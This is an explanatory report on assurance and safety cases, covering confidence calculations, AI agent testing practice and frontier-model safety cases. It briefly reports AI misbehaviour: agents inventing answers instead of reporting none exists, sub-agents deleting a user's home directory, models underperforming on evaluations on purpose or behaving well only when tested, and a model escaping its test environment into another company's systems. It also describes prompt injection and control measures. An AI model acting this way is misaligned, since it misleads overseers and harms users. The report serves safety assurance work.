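Bloomfield and Rushby once recommended two formulas for combining confidence in separate claims, but now reserve them for special cases because they make almost any large argument look hopeless. The first formula multiplies the confidence levels and applies when the claims are independent. If a goal depends on 20 such claims, each with 95 per cent confidence, the result is 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent. When the claims are not independent, a cautious assessor uses the second formula, which adds the doubts. Twenty doubts of 5 per cent add up to 100 per cent, which leaves no confidence.

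Bloomfield and Rushby now propose a method that depends on why a claim has several branches. If two branches support the same claim in different ways, the assessor multiplies the doubts. Suppose that testing gives 95 per cent confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and an automatic analysis of the code gives 90 per cent. The combined doubt is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, so the confidence is 99.5 per cent. The assessor then multiplies this by the confidence in the sideclaim that the two methods are independent. If confidence in the sideclaim is 90 per cent, the overall confidence is just under 90 per cent.

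This last step is too pessimistic. It makes the extra analysis appear to reduce confidence in the program, since testing alone gave 95 per cent. Multiplying counts the claim as false whenever the two methods aren't independent, even though the test results would still support it. If the assessor relies on testing alone in those cases, the result is 0.9 × 99.5 + 0.1 × 95, or about 99 per cent.

If the branches cover separate hazards, the assessor averages the confidence in each branch, weighted by each hazard's share of the risk. In one example, hazard 1 accounts for 60 per cent of the risk, hazard 2 for 30 per cent and everything else for 10 per cent. Confidence in the three branches is 90, 95 and 80 per cent, so the weighted average is 90.5 per cent.

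*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), a NASA study, examined twelve earlier methods and found examples in which nine gave implausible results. One argument covered 21 hazards, 20 of which depended on formal verification. When Graydon and Holloway changed the evidence for one hazard from good to almost worthless, the score for the whole system fell only from 0.80 to 0.77, and the case still passed. When they then relabelled 19 of the well-supported hazards as a single hazard, the score fell to 0.08, even though the system and its evidence were the same.

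Another method calculated 89.5 per cent confidence that the system was safe, based on 85 per cent confidence that the list of hazards was complete. When Graydon and Holloway reduced confidence in the list to 0.1 per cent, the calculated confidence in the system's safety was still 86.4 per cent.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that an assessor should calculate confidence only after judging the argument sound. An assessor who had almost no confidence in the hazard list would already have rejected the case. Even if the assessor carried on, Bloomfield and Rushby's formula would multiply by the confidence in the list and give a result below 0.1 per cent.

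Bloomfield and Rushby are less convincing about the effect of dividing hazards differently. With equal weights, branches at 95 and 50 per cent average 72.5 per cent, but splitting the stronger branch into ten similar ones raises the average to 90.9 per cent. They call this example contrived and expect confidence in each smaller branch to be lower. Weighting by risk is a better answer, because if the ten smaller branches together carry half the risk, the average stays at 72.5 per cent. Even with this weighting, a good average can hide one bad branch, and only the earlier judgement of soundness prevents this. An assessor who reports an average should also report the weakest branch.

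The inputs are a more serious problem because they are mostly opinions. In an experiment that Graydon and Holloway describe, 31 master's students assessed the same argument steps twice on a five-point scale, and their two answers typically differed by 0.6 to 1 point. Graydon and Holloway suggest checking whether different assessors get similar results, whether equally good arguments for one system get similar scores, and whether systems with high scores have fewer accidents. No method they reviewed had passed these tests.

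A rough figure can still help a team to decide where to work next. Suppose that an assessor is 95 per cent confident in the argument about hazard 2, and thinks that if it is wrong, the network may turn towards the intruder in 1 per cent of encounters. The expected rate is:

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0006

This figure is six times the limit, and most of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. Simulating more encounters of the same kind would barely change it, so the team should check the simulator instead. Present evidence doesn't justify using such a figure to approve a system.

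### A reviewer's procedure

A reviewer can work through a case in the following order. The examples refer to the case for the collision-avoidance network.

1. **Look for missing hazards.** Ask people who didn't write the case to make their own list before they read the team's, and compare both with accidents to similar systems. Here, the network might advise left and right turns in alternate seconds. Each turn could be safe, but the aircraft would fly straight on towards the intruder. Neither branch covers this hazard.
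2. **Find untested assumptions.** For each one, ask what evidence supports it and what would happen if it were false. The limit to one intruder is easy to overlook because it appears as context. If a second aircraft can enter the airspace, the unit needs a way to recognise that the case no longer applies.
3. **Check that the evidence bears on its claim.** Ask how likely the same evidence would be if the claim were false. Full code coverage, for example, is about as likely for a dangerous network as for a safe one. By contrast, 30,000 encounters without a wrong turn would have at most a 5 per cent chance if the true rate were above the limit. The reviewer should also compare checksums, because a proof about an earlier version of the weights supports nothing in this case.
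4. **Compare each conclusion with its support.** The goal for hazard 2 has 95 per cent confidence, but the top goal leaves out this qualification. A statement that the network "never" turns towards an intruder would be stronger still, and no number of simulated encounters could support it.
5. **Record each objection and its answer.** Include the objections that the team rejected, so that a later reviewer can see why.

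Bloomfield and Rushby express the third check as a formula, log(P(E | C) / P(E | not C)), where E is the evidence and C is the claim. A result of zero means the evidence doesn't help tell whether the claim is true.

*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form for recording defeaters, which are objections to claims in the assurance case. The form has 16 criteria, derived from 46 papers and arranged under who, what, when, where, why and how. A card records who raised the objection, which version of the system it concerns, what risk remains after the team's answer, and what should cause the team to look at the objection again. In the paper's example, the claim is that a drone can fly safely in the current wind, and the defeater is that there may be unexpected wind shear higher up. Gohar and colleagues tried the cards on two systems but haven't yet studied whether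 the cards help other engineers.

### Keeping the case current

An assurance case applies to one version of a system in one use. Kapusta and colleagues make maintenance the last of three phases, after preparing for assurance and establishing it. For the collision-avoidance network, four kinds of event would reopen different parts of the case:

| Event | What the team must do again |
|---|---|
| Retraining | The proof, the simulated encounters and the comparison with the aircraft's version; use new encounters if developers studied failures on the old ones |
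| New processor or compiler | The comparison between the verified network and the aircraft's version |
| Use in busier airspace | The operating conditions, the list of hazards, region X and the mix of simulated encounters |
| Incident in service | Any assumption that the incident contradicts, and every goal that depends on it |

Retraining is easier to manage than a change of use, because the new weights have a new checksum and the team can rerun the proof and the simulations automatically. The team is more likely to miss a change of use, because the software stays the same and every test still passes, even though the tests may no longer represent the airspace.

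*ACCESS* (2024) cites research that found engineers mostly manage the effects of changes on assurance cases by hand, sometimes without any trace links. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes automating more of this work. In its design, each goal has tags that identify the monitor that checks its assumptions and the resources needed to replace its evidence. If a monitor detects a violation, or confidence falls below a threshold such as 0.95, the software reopens the goal.

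They have built the part of this design that applies before deployment. Their example is a robot that visits four points in a nuclear store and measures radiation. A controller slows the robot when radiation reaches a warning level and stops it at a critical level. The team checked a model of the controller with two tools. FDR4, which explores every possible sequence of events, confirmed that the controller can't get stuck and always responds the same way to the same events. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, calculates how likely different outcomes are.

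Whenever an engineer saves the file of properties, a plugin called PRISM2GSN runs PRISM and writes the results into a new GSN argument for the assurance case. The top goal is that the system satisfies the listed properties. Below it, each property has its own goal, with the formula as context and PRISM's result as the solution. The engineers still add the tags and link the FDR4 results by hand. Monitoring in service and handling later changes remain future work. The robot's model has no learned component.

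This removes copying errors and out-of-date results, which are problems in large cases. However, the generated argument doesn't show that the robot is safe, because it doesn't connect the properties to a list of hazards. The results also depend on assumed probabilities. In the model, the robot has a 1 per cent chance of entering a forbidden zone on each move, so over four moves the chance is at most about 4 per cent. PRISM calculates this correctly, but the result is reliable only if the 1 per cent is accurate.

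A reviewer must also check that each formula has its intended meaning. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe one property as guaranteeing that warning-level radiation always makes the controller enter its cautious mode. The printed formula instead requires every mission to eventually reach a state in which radiation is at warning level and the controller is in its cautious mode. In their model, a robot can finish its mission without encountering raised radiation, so the formula is false even if the controller always responds correctly. A plugin that regenerates the argument at every save will reproduce this kind of mistake.

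### Do assurance cases make systems safer?

The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire in flight over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the official inquiry, attributed the fire to fuel that leaked onto hot pipes in a part of the aircraft the crew couldn't reach.

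BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft. It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to extracts from the inquiry's report in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) found that the safety case was full of errors and missed the most important dangers. Haddon-Cave's explanation, quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, was that the people involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying, so the work became "essentially a paperwork and 'tick-box' exercise".

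Haddon-Cave also concluded that a case prepared with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risks and prevented the accident. He was therefore criticising how people carried out the work, and defenders of safety cases can fairly cite his review. But the bad case also did harm, because its existence suggested that someone had looked for such dangers. Anyone who commissions a case should be able to name a hazard it uncovered or a design change it caused, because a case that did neither may also have been just paperwork.

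The assumption that the Nimrod was safe is an extreme example of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, has argued that safety cases may do harm for such reasons, even apart from their cost. Habli and colleagues, who work on safety cases, consider the risk of confirmation bias a credible objection. But they reject the complaint that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, because the method calls for writing them alongside the design.

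Assurance 2.0 is partly a response to this bias. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes how Assurance 2.0 users search for defeaters and write counter-cases, which argue for the opposite conclusion. This should help, especially if the people who write the counter-case don't depend on the project's success. But a team that believes its product is safe can still list defeaters as a formality.

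There is little evidence that safety cases reduce accidents. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015) describe twelve uses in a range of fields, but these examples don't show what would have happened without a safety case. Habli and colleagues found little serious research on whether the effort spent on safety cases would do more good elsewhere. The main study they discuss relies on earlier literature and on interviews in which practitioners assessed their own work. Habli and colleagues regard accounts of successful large projects as little more than detailed anecdotes.

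Better evidence would be hard to get. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) points out that industries use safety cases mainly against rare, severe accidents, which provide few data. Suppose one installation in 1,000 has a major accident each year and safety cases halve this rate. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, researchers would need about 47,000 years of operation with safety cases and as many without. The two groups would also have to be alike in other respects, and companies rarely publish their safety cases.

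The same difficulty affects other safety methods, so Habli and colleagues prefer to ask when a safety case works better than the alternatives. One alternative is a detailed standard that prescribes what to do. As Graydon and Holloway recount, a British committee concluded in the 1970s that such rules encouraged people to comply without thinking and were often out of date by the time they took effect. Outdated rules are an especially serious problem for machine learning, as the delays to ED-324 show. This is a good practical reason to use assurance cases for learned components, though they have not been proven to reduce accidents.

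Habli and colleagues suggest that an assurance case may work by making engineers understand their system better, and that automation could remove this benefit. Researchers could test this without waiting for accidents by giving several teams the same design with known faults, having some teams write the argument themselves and others review an automatically generated one, and counting the faults each team finds.

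## How everyday AI engineering differs from these methods

Most teams that build AI products don't have to convince a regulator before they release them. Researchers have used interviews, surveys and public code to study how these teams work. Many of the studies from 2025 and 2026 are about agents, programs that let a language model choose and carry out actions, such as running a command or sending an email.

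### What older studies found

Technical debt is work that a team postpones and must do later with more effort. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley and colleagues at Google argued that machine-learning systems accumulate it easily because a change to any part can alter the behaviour of the rest. Amershi and colleagues (2019) found that teams at Microsoft had particular difficulty finding, managing and versioning data. Serban and colleagues (2020) asked 313 practitioners about 29 recommended practices and found that larger and more experienced teams followed more of them. Sambasivan and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 practitioners and found that 92 per cent had seen neglected data work cause problems later in a project.

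*The Product Beyond the Model* (Nahar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) identified 262 open-source products that use machine learning and examined 30 of them closely. Few of the 30 had tests for their models, an automated process for getting from data to finished model, or monitoring of the product in use.

Many teams now build on models they didn't train. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams whose agents were in use or on trial, and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had such agents. Fourteen of the 20 teams used an existing model without further training.

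These teams have less training data to manage, but they still need data to evaluate their agents. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), Lyu, Williams and colleagues interviewed 20 people who build software-engineering agents and surveyed 80. One interviewee said that building a realistic test environment takes a lot of work that nobody notices, much as Sambasivan and colleagues had found for training data. Fifteen of the 20 interviewees worked at large technology companies, so practice elsewhere may be less developed.

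### Benchmark scores in place of requirements

An agent that reads customers' emails and can issue refunds might be required never to refund more than the customer paid, and to pass the request to a person if it can't find the order. A good score on a public benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, isn't evidence that the agent meets either requirement.

A model's score in one product may not apply to the same model in another. In *AlphaEval* (2026), a benchmark of 94 tasks from seven companies, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 64 points out of 100 in Anthropic's Claude Code but 53 in OpenAI's Codex. An average can also hide a serious fault. When a purchasing problem had no solution that met every constraint, the agents made one up in most of their responses instead of reporting that none existed.

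Eighteen of the 20 people Lyu and colleagues interviewed lacked a trustworthy way to tell whether an agent's output was good. Teams often judge agents by whatever software tests already exist, even if those tests are out of date and reject a better solution. One interviewee said that developers optimise for public benchmarks so heavily that a benchmark becomes useless within about three months. Pan and colleagues found that 15 of the 20 teams they studied had no benchmark and relied instead on user feedback, monitoring and trials that compare two versions on different users.

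The remedy is to list the failures that matter, set a permitted rate for each, and write tests for them before building the agent. In the survey by Lyu and colleagues, 75 per cent of respondents rated it effective to decide, before assigning a task, how to check the output.

### Hazards without tests

Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, examined the code, documentation and tests of 157 open-source agent projects:

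| Kind of test | Projects that have it |
|---|---|
| Conventional software tests | 137 (87%) |
| Tests of security or safety limits | 95 (61%) |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or simulated attacks | 78 (50%) |
| Tests with hostile inputs, such as prompt injection | 8 (5%) |

In prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in a web page, file or email, and the model follows them. Dai and colleagues found 45 projects in which such untrusted material might influence a later action. At least 37 of these projects had no visible test with hostile inputs. These are possible dangers that need review, not confirmed faults, and some teams may test in private.

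A team can close this gap by tracing each hazard to a requirement, a control and a test. For the refund agent, one hazard is an email that persuades it to send money to a stranger. The requirement would be that refunds go only to the account that paid, and the control could be ordinary code that rejects any other refund. The test would send the agent many such emails and confirm that no refund goes through.

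Limits on an agent's actions should not depend on its prompt. An interviewee told Lyu and colleagues about an agent that started several thousand sub-agents, which lost track of their instructions and deleted the user's home directory. In the survey, 81 per cent of respondents rated enforcing limits on high-risk actions outside the prompt as effective, for instance by checking each action before it runs. Such a check works like the shields that block a robot's unsafe movements.

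Even the ordinary code around the model gets too little testing. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) studied ten popular open-source agents, including OpenClaw. On average, the developers' tests ran only 44 per cent of the lines that depend on the model's output. DO-178C would require tests to run all of them for software at level C or above. Xiong and colleagues also planted small faults in the code, and the tests caught about a third of them. They then built a tool to generate better tests, and those tests found 122 bugs, 88 of them previously unknown.

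### Datasets without versions and results that vary

Teams often start with a few questions and expert answers, then add cases from real use. This improves the test set but makes new scores hard to compare with old ones. Suppose the refund agent passes 180 of 200 cases, and the team adds 50 difficult ones, of which it passes 20. Its score falls from 90 to 80 per cent even though the agent has not changed. The team can keep scores comparable by giving each version of the dataset an identifier, recording that identifier with every score, and comparing two agents only on the same version.

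Scores also vary when nothing has changed. An interviewee in Lyu and colleagues' study ran the same model and software twice, got different scores, and couldn't tell whether a failure came from chance or a design fault. *AlphaEval* reports its best agent's score as 64.4 ± 1.8 and calls this a 95 per cent confidence interval, but 1.8 is the standard deviation of three runs. With so few runs, the interval should be about ± 4.5, wide enough to include the scores of the agents in second and third place.

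Detecting a small change in an agent's success rate takes many runs. If one version of an agent completes 90 per cent of tasks and the next completes 85 per cent, a team needs nearly 700 independent runs of each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5 per cent significance level. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) calls for test tools that check the spread of results over repeated runs and can replay a recorded run. Replay helps a developer find a fault that may not appear in the next run. The team also needs to record the versions of the model, prompt, tools and software behind each result.

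### A supplier's model that changes

A supplier's model update can change how a product behaves even when the team's own code and prompts stay the same. Lyu and colleagues call this "change nothing, change everything", adapting a principle from Sculley and colleagues. Even a better model can make a product worse, because rules that developers added to work around the old model's weaknesses can interfere with the new one. Pan and colleagues found teams that kept old models running alongside new ones because an upgrade would have broken their workflows.

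The supplier carries out the first V of the W-shaped lifecycle, and the product team usually can't inspect the evidence from it. The team should therefore treat each new version of the model as a new component. If the supplier offers dated versions, the team can stay on one and test its replacement before switching. If not, the team can run the same set of tasks regularly and investigate any large change in the results. Limits that the team enforces in its own code, such as the check on refund accounts, apply whichever model is running.

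### Prompts and tools changed without retesting

*Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,262 changes to prompts in 243 public code repositories. Developers mentioned only 21.9 per cent of these changes in the notes that accompany each update, and some changes made a prompt contradict itself. Developers also write standing instructions for coding agents, but these instructions rarely cover security or performance, according to research cited in *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects* (2026).

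Practice has improved in at least some places. Lyu and colleagues describe teams that review prompts, store them with the code and test them. In *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026) show how to automate part of this. Their tests replace the model with fixed replies, record the agent's steps and compare them with the expected steps. For example, a test could supply a reply that requests a £5,000 refund and confirm that the agent's code blocks the refund.

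These tests are repeatable and take few resources to run, but because they use a fixed reply, they don't measure how the real model responds to a new prompt. After changing a prompt or a tool's description, the team must also run the evaluation tasks with the real model.

### Code that nobody has read closely

Lyu and colleagues interviewed one person who had written no code by hand for six months but had submitted more than 100,000 lines. Another interviewee said that a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000, and that people had started to give up reading them. At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer would need 75 hours to read 15,000 lines. Lyu and colleagues use the term "comprehension debt" for code that a team accepts because it works, before anyone understands it well enough to change it safely.

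Some teams let agents maintain this code and rely on tests to catch mistakes. Only 54 per cent of survey respondents rated this effective, the lowest figure among the 12 remedies in the study. More respondents, 67 per cent, rated it effective to keep the specifications and tests so that an agent can rewrite the code from scratch. Both approaches depend on the tests. If an agent misunderstands a requirement and then writes both the code and its tests, the tests may pass even though the code is wrong.

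It would be safer for a person to be responsible for the requirements and the most important tests. Reviewers could then concentrate on code where a mistake would do the most harm, such as code that makes payments. DO-178C follows the same principle by requiring more independent checks at higher criticality levels. Coverage analysis would also help find unused code, such as the uncalled function that one interviewee found alongside 1,000 duplicated lines.

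### Is the field immature, or is the work different?

One explanation for these gaps is that the field is young and will adopt ordinary engineering standards as it matures. Some teams now store and test their prompts, which supports this view. So does the variation in test coverage among the agents that Xiong and colleagues studied, because it shows that the low average doesn't reflect a technical limit. Tests of Kimi Code, a coding agent, reach 93 per cent of the lines that depend on the model's output, while tests of RD-Agent, a research agent, reach 5 per cent.

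Others argue that exploratory work can't follow a staged process because nobody can specify a good result in advance. Pan and colleagues describe an agent that helps clinicians get insurance approval. Its developers may learn of a mistake only when a payment fails or a patient's approval is late. Coding agents are unusual because a program can quickly check much of their work, but tests still don't measure whether a change is easy to maintain.

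Lifecycles such as CRISP-ML(Q) and AMLAS allow for repeated work, so the need to repeat it is not a serious obstacle. Villamizar and colleagues also build on a method that specifies what the documents must contain but lets the team choose its process. The lack of a specification is a real obstacle, but it doesn't explain most of the gaps. A team can record which model it used, keep versions of its data and test its payment code even if it can't define what makes an email good.

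Haste and priorities explain more of the gap between everyday AI engineering and these methods. One interviewee told Lyu and colleagues that everyone knows the danger, but "for efficiency, we run with our eyes closed". In a survey by Pan and colleagues, 38 per cent of practitioners ranked technical performance as their top challenge, while only 3 per cent ranked governance first.

Some teams respond to the missing specification by narrowing the task. Pan and colleagues found that 68 per cent of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Some agents could read a company's live systems but not change them. A team that limits its agent in this way has much of the material it would need to write a safety argument.

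### Assurance checks in the release pipeline

A release pipeline is a series of automatic steps that test a change and deliver it to users. If the pipeline also checks the evidence for an assurance case, a team can release often without letting the case go out of date. Kapusta and colleagues propose an iterative process with explicit approval gates, in which existing safety, cybersecurity and ethics documents become evidence in one argument, so that teams don't have to repeat tests. For the refund agent, the gates might work like this:

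| Change | What the pipeline runs | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt or tool description | Repeated evaluation tasks and hostile emails | Whether any drop in performance is acceptable |
| Supplier's model | The full evaluation on the old and new versions | Whether and when to switch |
| Code around the model | Software tests and coverage analysis | Whether the payment code is correct |
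| New permission, such as closing accounts | Nothing until the team has written new tests | Which new hazards the permission creates |

Cost is the main practical problem, since every evaluation task requires running the model. Lyu and colleagues report that some teams test a representative sample first and run more expensive checks later. Teams still have to run the full set before release, because a small sample will miss rare failures. An automatic gate also can't detect a hazard that nobody has written a test for, so someone has to review the list of hazards regularly.

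### A prototype for third-party assurance

Teams usually run such checks on their own work. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, designed a procedure for outside assessors. They borrow a distinction from accounting, in which an audit checks results and assurance also examines the process behind them. The assessor works in four steps:

1. Identify the people in six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users and members of affected communities. A chart shows what each role is responsible for at each stage.
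2. Interview them with questions written for their roles, and collect the data, code, models and documents.
3. Grade the process and its outcomes at every stage, on a four-level scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". For example, a team that never considered how people do the task at present gets the lowest grade for that part of the process.
4. Give the whole system one of four verdicts and recommend improvements. One of the verdicts is that the assessor had inadequate access.

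Kim and colleagues tried this on two systems. The first was a private firm's tool for labelling business documents, which the firm had already abandoned. They learned from four interviews that managers had pushed for the project to show they were doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it was feasible. The developers hadn't consulted the intended users enough and ended up "building something that no one was asking for". The second was a public agency's system for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing. One of the seven interviewees, a user, wanted to know how the model affected people but had no way to find out. Staff turnover had left gaps in what both teams knew about earlier decisions.

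Six experts in assurance, auditing or governance also reviewed the procedure. Most found it comprehensive and expected it to be usable, but one thought it was too general and another thought it was less suited to general-purpose AI. Several warned that different assessors might reach different judgements.

The trials show that interviews can expose poor decisions, but they didn't test the whole procedure. Kim and colleagues applied it themselves and didn't collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation. On their own scale, an assessor without those materials should probably report inadequate access. The researchers also didn't measure whether their recommendations improved either system. They intend all the categories to count equally, but a serious hazard should count for more than a poor fit with office routines.

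They suggest that an organisation with a limited budget should commission an assessment while it is still deciding whether to build the system. This might have prevented the document tool project. But one expert couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to outside assurance, so customers or regulators may have to require it.

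## Safety cases for the most capable general-purpose models

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available. People ask such models to do almost anything they can put into words, so developers, unlike the designers of a collision-avoidance network, can't list the situations in which their system will be used. In 2024, researchers began to adapt the safety case to frontier models by concentrating on a few very severe harms, such as large cyber-attacks. OpenAI now wants to build up to safety cases for training its most capable models.

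### The first proposals

Much of the later work builds on two papers, as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* recounts. In one of them, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Marie Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts. For a model that might help people break into computers, the parts could be:

- scope: one version of the model, available to the public through a website with certain filters switched on
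- objectives: a definition of "safe enough", such as a limit on how much the model may add to the expected damage from cyber-attacks
- argument: the reasons why the evidence shows that the model meets this limit
- evidence: test results, records of misuse and the opinions of security experts

The paper urges governments to encourage companies to write and share safety cases, and to consider using them to check compliance with any future regulation.

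In the other paper, Joshua Clymer and colleagues sort the possible arguments into four kinds:

| Kind of argument | What the developer has to show | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model can't cause the harm, even if someone wants it to | Better tools or instructions bring out the ability |
| Control | The measures around the model would prevent the harm | Someone, or the model itself, finds a way round the measures |
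| Trustworthiness | The model could cause the harm but will behave as intended | The model behaves well only when it recognises a test |
| Deference | Trustworthy AI advisers judge that the model is safe | The advisers are wrong or dishonest |

The order roughly follows how capable the models are. Showing inability is enough for a weak model. If a model could do damage, its developer needs controls, and if the developer can't rely on those controls, it also needs grounds to trust the model. Deference is for a future in which people can no longer assess the models themselves.

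### Arguing that a model can't do the harm

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, produced the best-known example of an inability argument. Buhl, Korbak and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, offer a template for arguing that a model's hacking abilities pose no unacceptable risk. It uses the Claims-Arguments-Evidence notation and has four main steps, illustrated here with an invented example:

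1. Describe how the model could lead to serious harm. For instance, an inexperienced criminal might use it to break into a hospital's network.
2. Choose proxy tasks, which are tests that stand in for the real attack. One might be to get from an ordinary user's account to the main server of a simulated network.
3. Set the test conditions, including the model's tools, the number of attempts and any human help. They should be at least as favourable as a real attacker's.
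4. Run the tests and compare the results with a limit fixed in advance.

The developer then argues that a model able to enable the attack would succeed at the proxy tasks, that this model fails them, and that it therefore can't enable the attack. The first claim is the hardest to support. A criminal who can already move through a network may need the model only to write a convincing email, which a model that fails the simulated attack could still do.

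A run of failed attempts can also prove less than it seems to. Suppose the model fails all 50 attempts at a task. If its true success rate were 1 per cent, it would still have a 61 per cent chance of failing all 50. But an attacker who made 300 attempts with the same model would have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, assuming that the attempts are independent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that this attacker's chance of success is at most 5 per cent, testers would need about 17,500 attempts without a success.

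Specialists in safety assurance have criticised how the template connects its claims to its evidence. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" rests on evidence with no argument linking the two. Testers mostly build their tests from known attacks, so a developer would have to explain why a system that fails at these is unlikely to carry out a new kind of attack.

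### When the model passes the tests

Inability arguments about hacking became harder to make as models improved. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that in 2023 models could do apprentice-level cyber tasks, which need less than a year's experience. By 2025, they had begun to complete tasks that typically need more than ten years' experience. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that in August 2026 OpenAI's next model, Astra, was close to the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber ability.

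If a model succeeds at a proxy task, a safety argument that relied on it failing no longer holds. The developer can choose harder tasks, but must then explain why success at the easier ones isn't dangerous. Otherwise, the developer has to argue that controls on the model would prevent harm or that the model itself can be trusted.

A model's failure on a capability test has also become harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools and prompting may reveal more. This is sensible, but an argument that a model lacks a capability needs an upper bound. OpenAI partly addresses this by sometimes treating a model as having crossed a threshold when it can't rule that out, which rightly counts doubt against the claim of inability.

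A model might also fail an evaluation on purpose. The lowest of OpenAI's three tiers for loss of control already includes models that can recognise an evaluation if prompted and may subtly underperform when told to. If a developer suspects that a model would underperform without being told to, the model's failures are weak evidence of inability. The developer must first show that the model was trying, which requires some of the same evidence as a trustworthiness argument.

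### OpenAI's guidelines for training

The early proposals mainly concerned the decision to release a model. OpenAI turned its attention to earlier stages after an unreleased model escaped its test environment in July 2026 and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and began to rewrite its safety rules, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes.

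OpenAI gives several reasons why models can do harm during training, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. The models have not yet had the safety training and reviews required for release. Researchers may also run them on a larger scale than customers do, such as 10,000 agents working together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. Training also involves a huge number of actions that nobody checks one by one.

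In OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, the company says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be good enough to count as a safety case. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives a detailed account of the process:

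1. The training team argues that the run is safe. Its argument covers how training discourages bad behaviour, how the team isolates the model and how it monitors the model.
2. Another team member writes a dissent, which looks for flaws in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to reply.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
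4. The run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI starts a plan to pause every affected run.

The written dissent resembles the counter-case in Assurance 2.0, and the duty to reply makes it harder to ignore. Its value will depend on who writes it. A colleague who knows the training run well can find technical faults that an outsider would miss, but may hesitate to delay a project that friends have worked on for months. Hawkins and colleagues recommend matching the checker's independence to the risk. For a frontier model, that would mean at least one dissent from outside the team.

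The veto has a similar weakness, because a head of safety who reports to the head of research may find it hard to block that person's project. The head of safety has to be free to refuse because the research leaders responsible for a run have an interest in it going ahead, and some of them vote on its safety case. OpenAI wants these leaders to answer for the safety case in their performance reviews, which gives them a reason to take it seriously but doesn't remove that interest. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that OpenAI made safety part of its research organisation in July and that its head of safety left at the same time.

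After a serious incident, investigators try to find out how training produced the behaviour. They may change one part of the training to see whether the behaviour disappears, or rerun the model from an earlier point to see how often the behaviour recurs. Staff get regular updates and can apply to see the original records. OpenAI promises to tell affected outsiders as soon as possible, and to publish the findings and the changes it makes.

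The guidelines also call for traceability. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), OpenAI wants to be able to identify everything it has used a misbehaving model for, such as writing training data or grading another model's answers. This matters because a faulty grader can reward the same fault in the next model.

OpenAI says that auditors should get enough access to check whether a safety case is valid. The company later dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, who had co-written AISI's template, Jasmine Wang, who had helped lead OpenAI's safety cases programme, and Balesni. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they ask the company to honour its September promise to give independent evaluators continuing access like an employee's. They fear that OpenAI will use their dismissal, which they consider unjustified, as a reason to restrict that access.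 The letter is their own account of a dispute, but their recommendation is sound regardless of who is right about the dismissals, because without outside access only the company's own employees can check its safety cases.

### Reviews before staff use and release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into three stages. Before a model moves to the next stage, both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review.

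| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections | Examples of checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in an isolated environment | Isolation and monitoring | A safety argument for the training run |
| Staff use | Employees, in their everyday work | The model's own behaviour, automatic filters and monitoring | Tests of how the model behaves and how easily people can monitor it |
| Release | Customers and the public | The model's own behaviour, filters and investigation of misuse | More safety tests, a published report and, for the most capable models, tests by outsiders |

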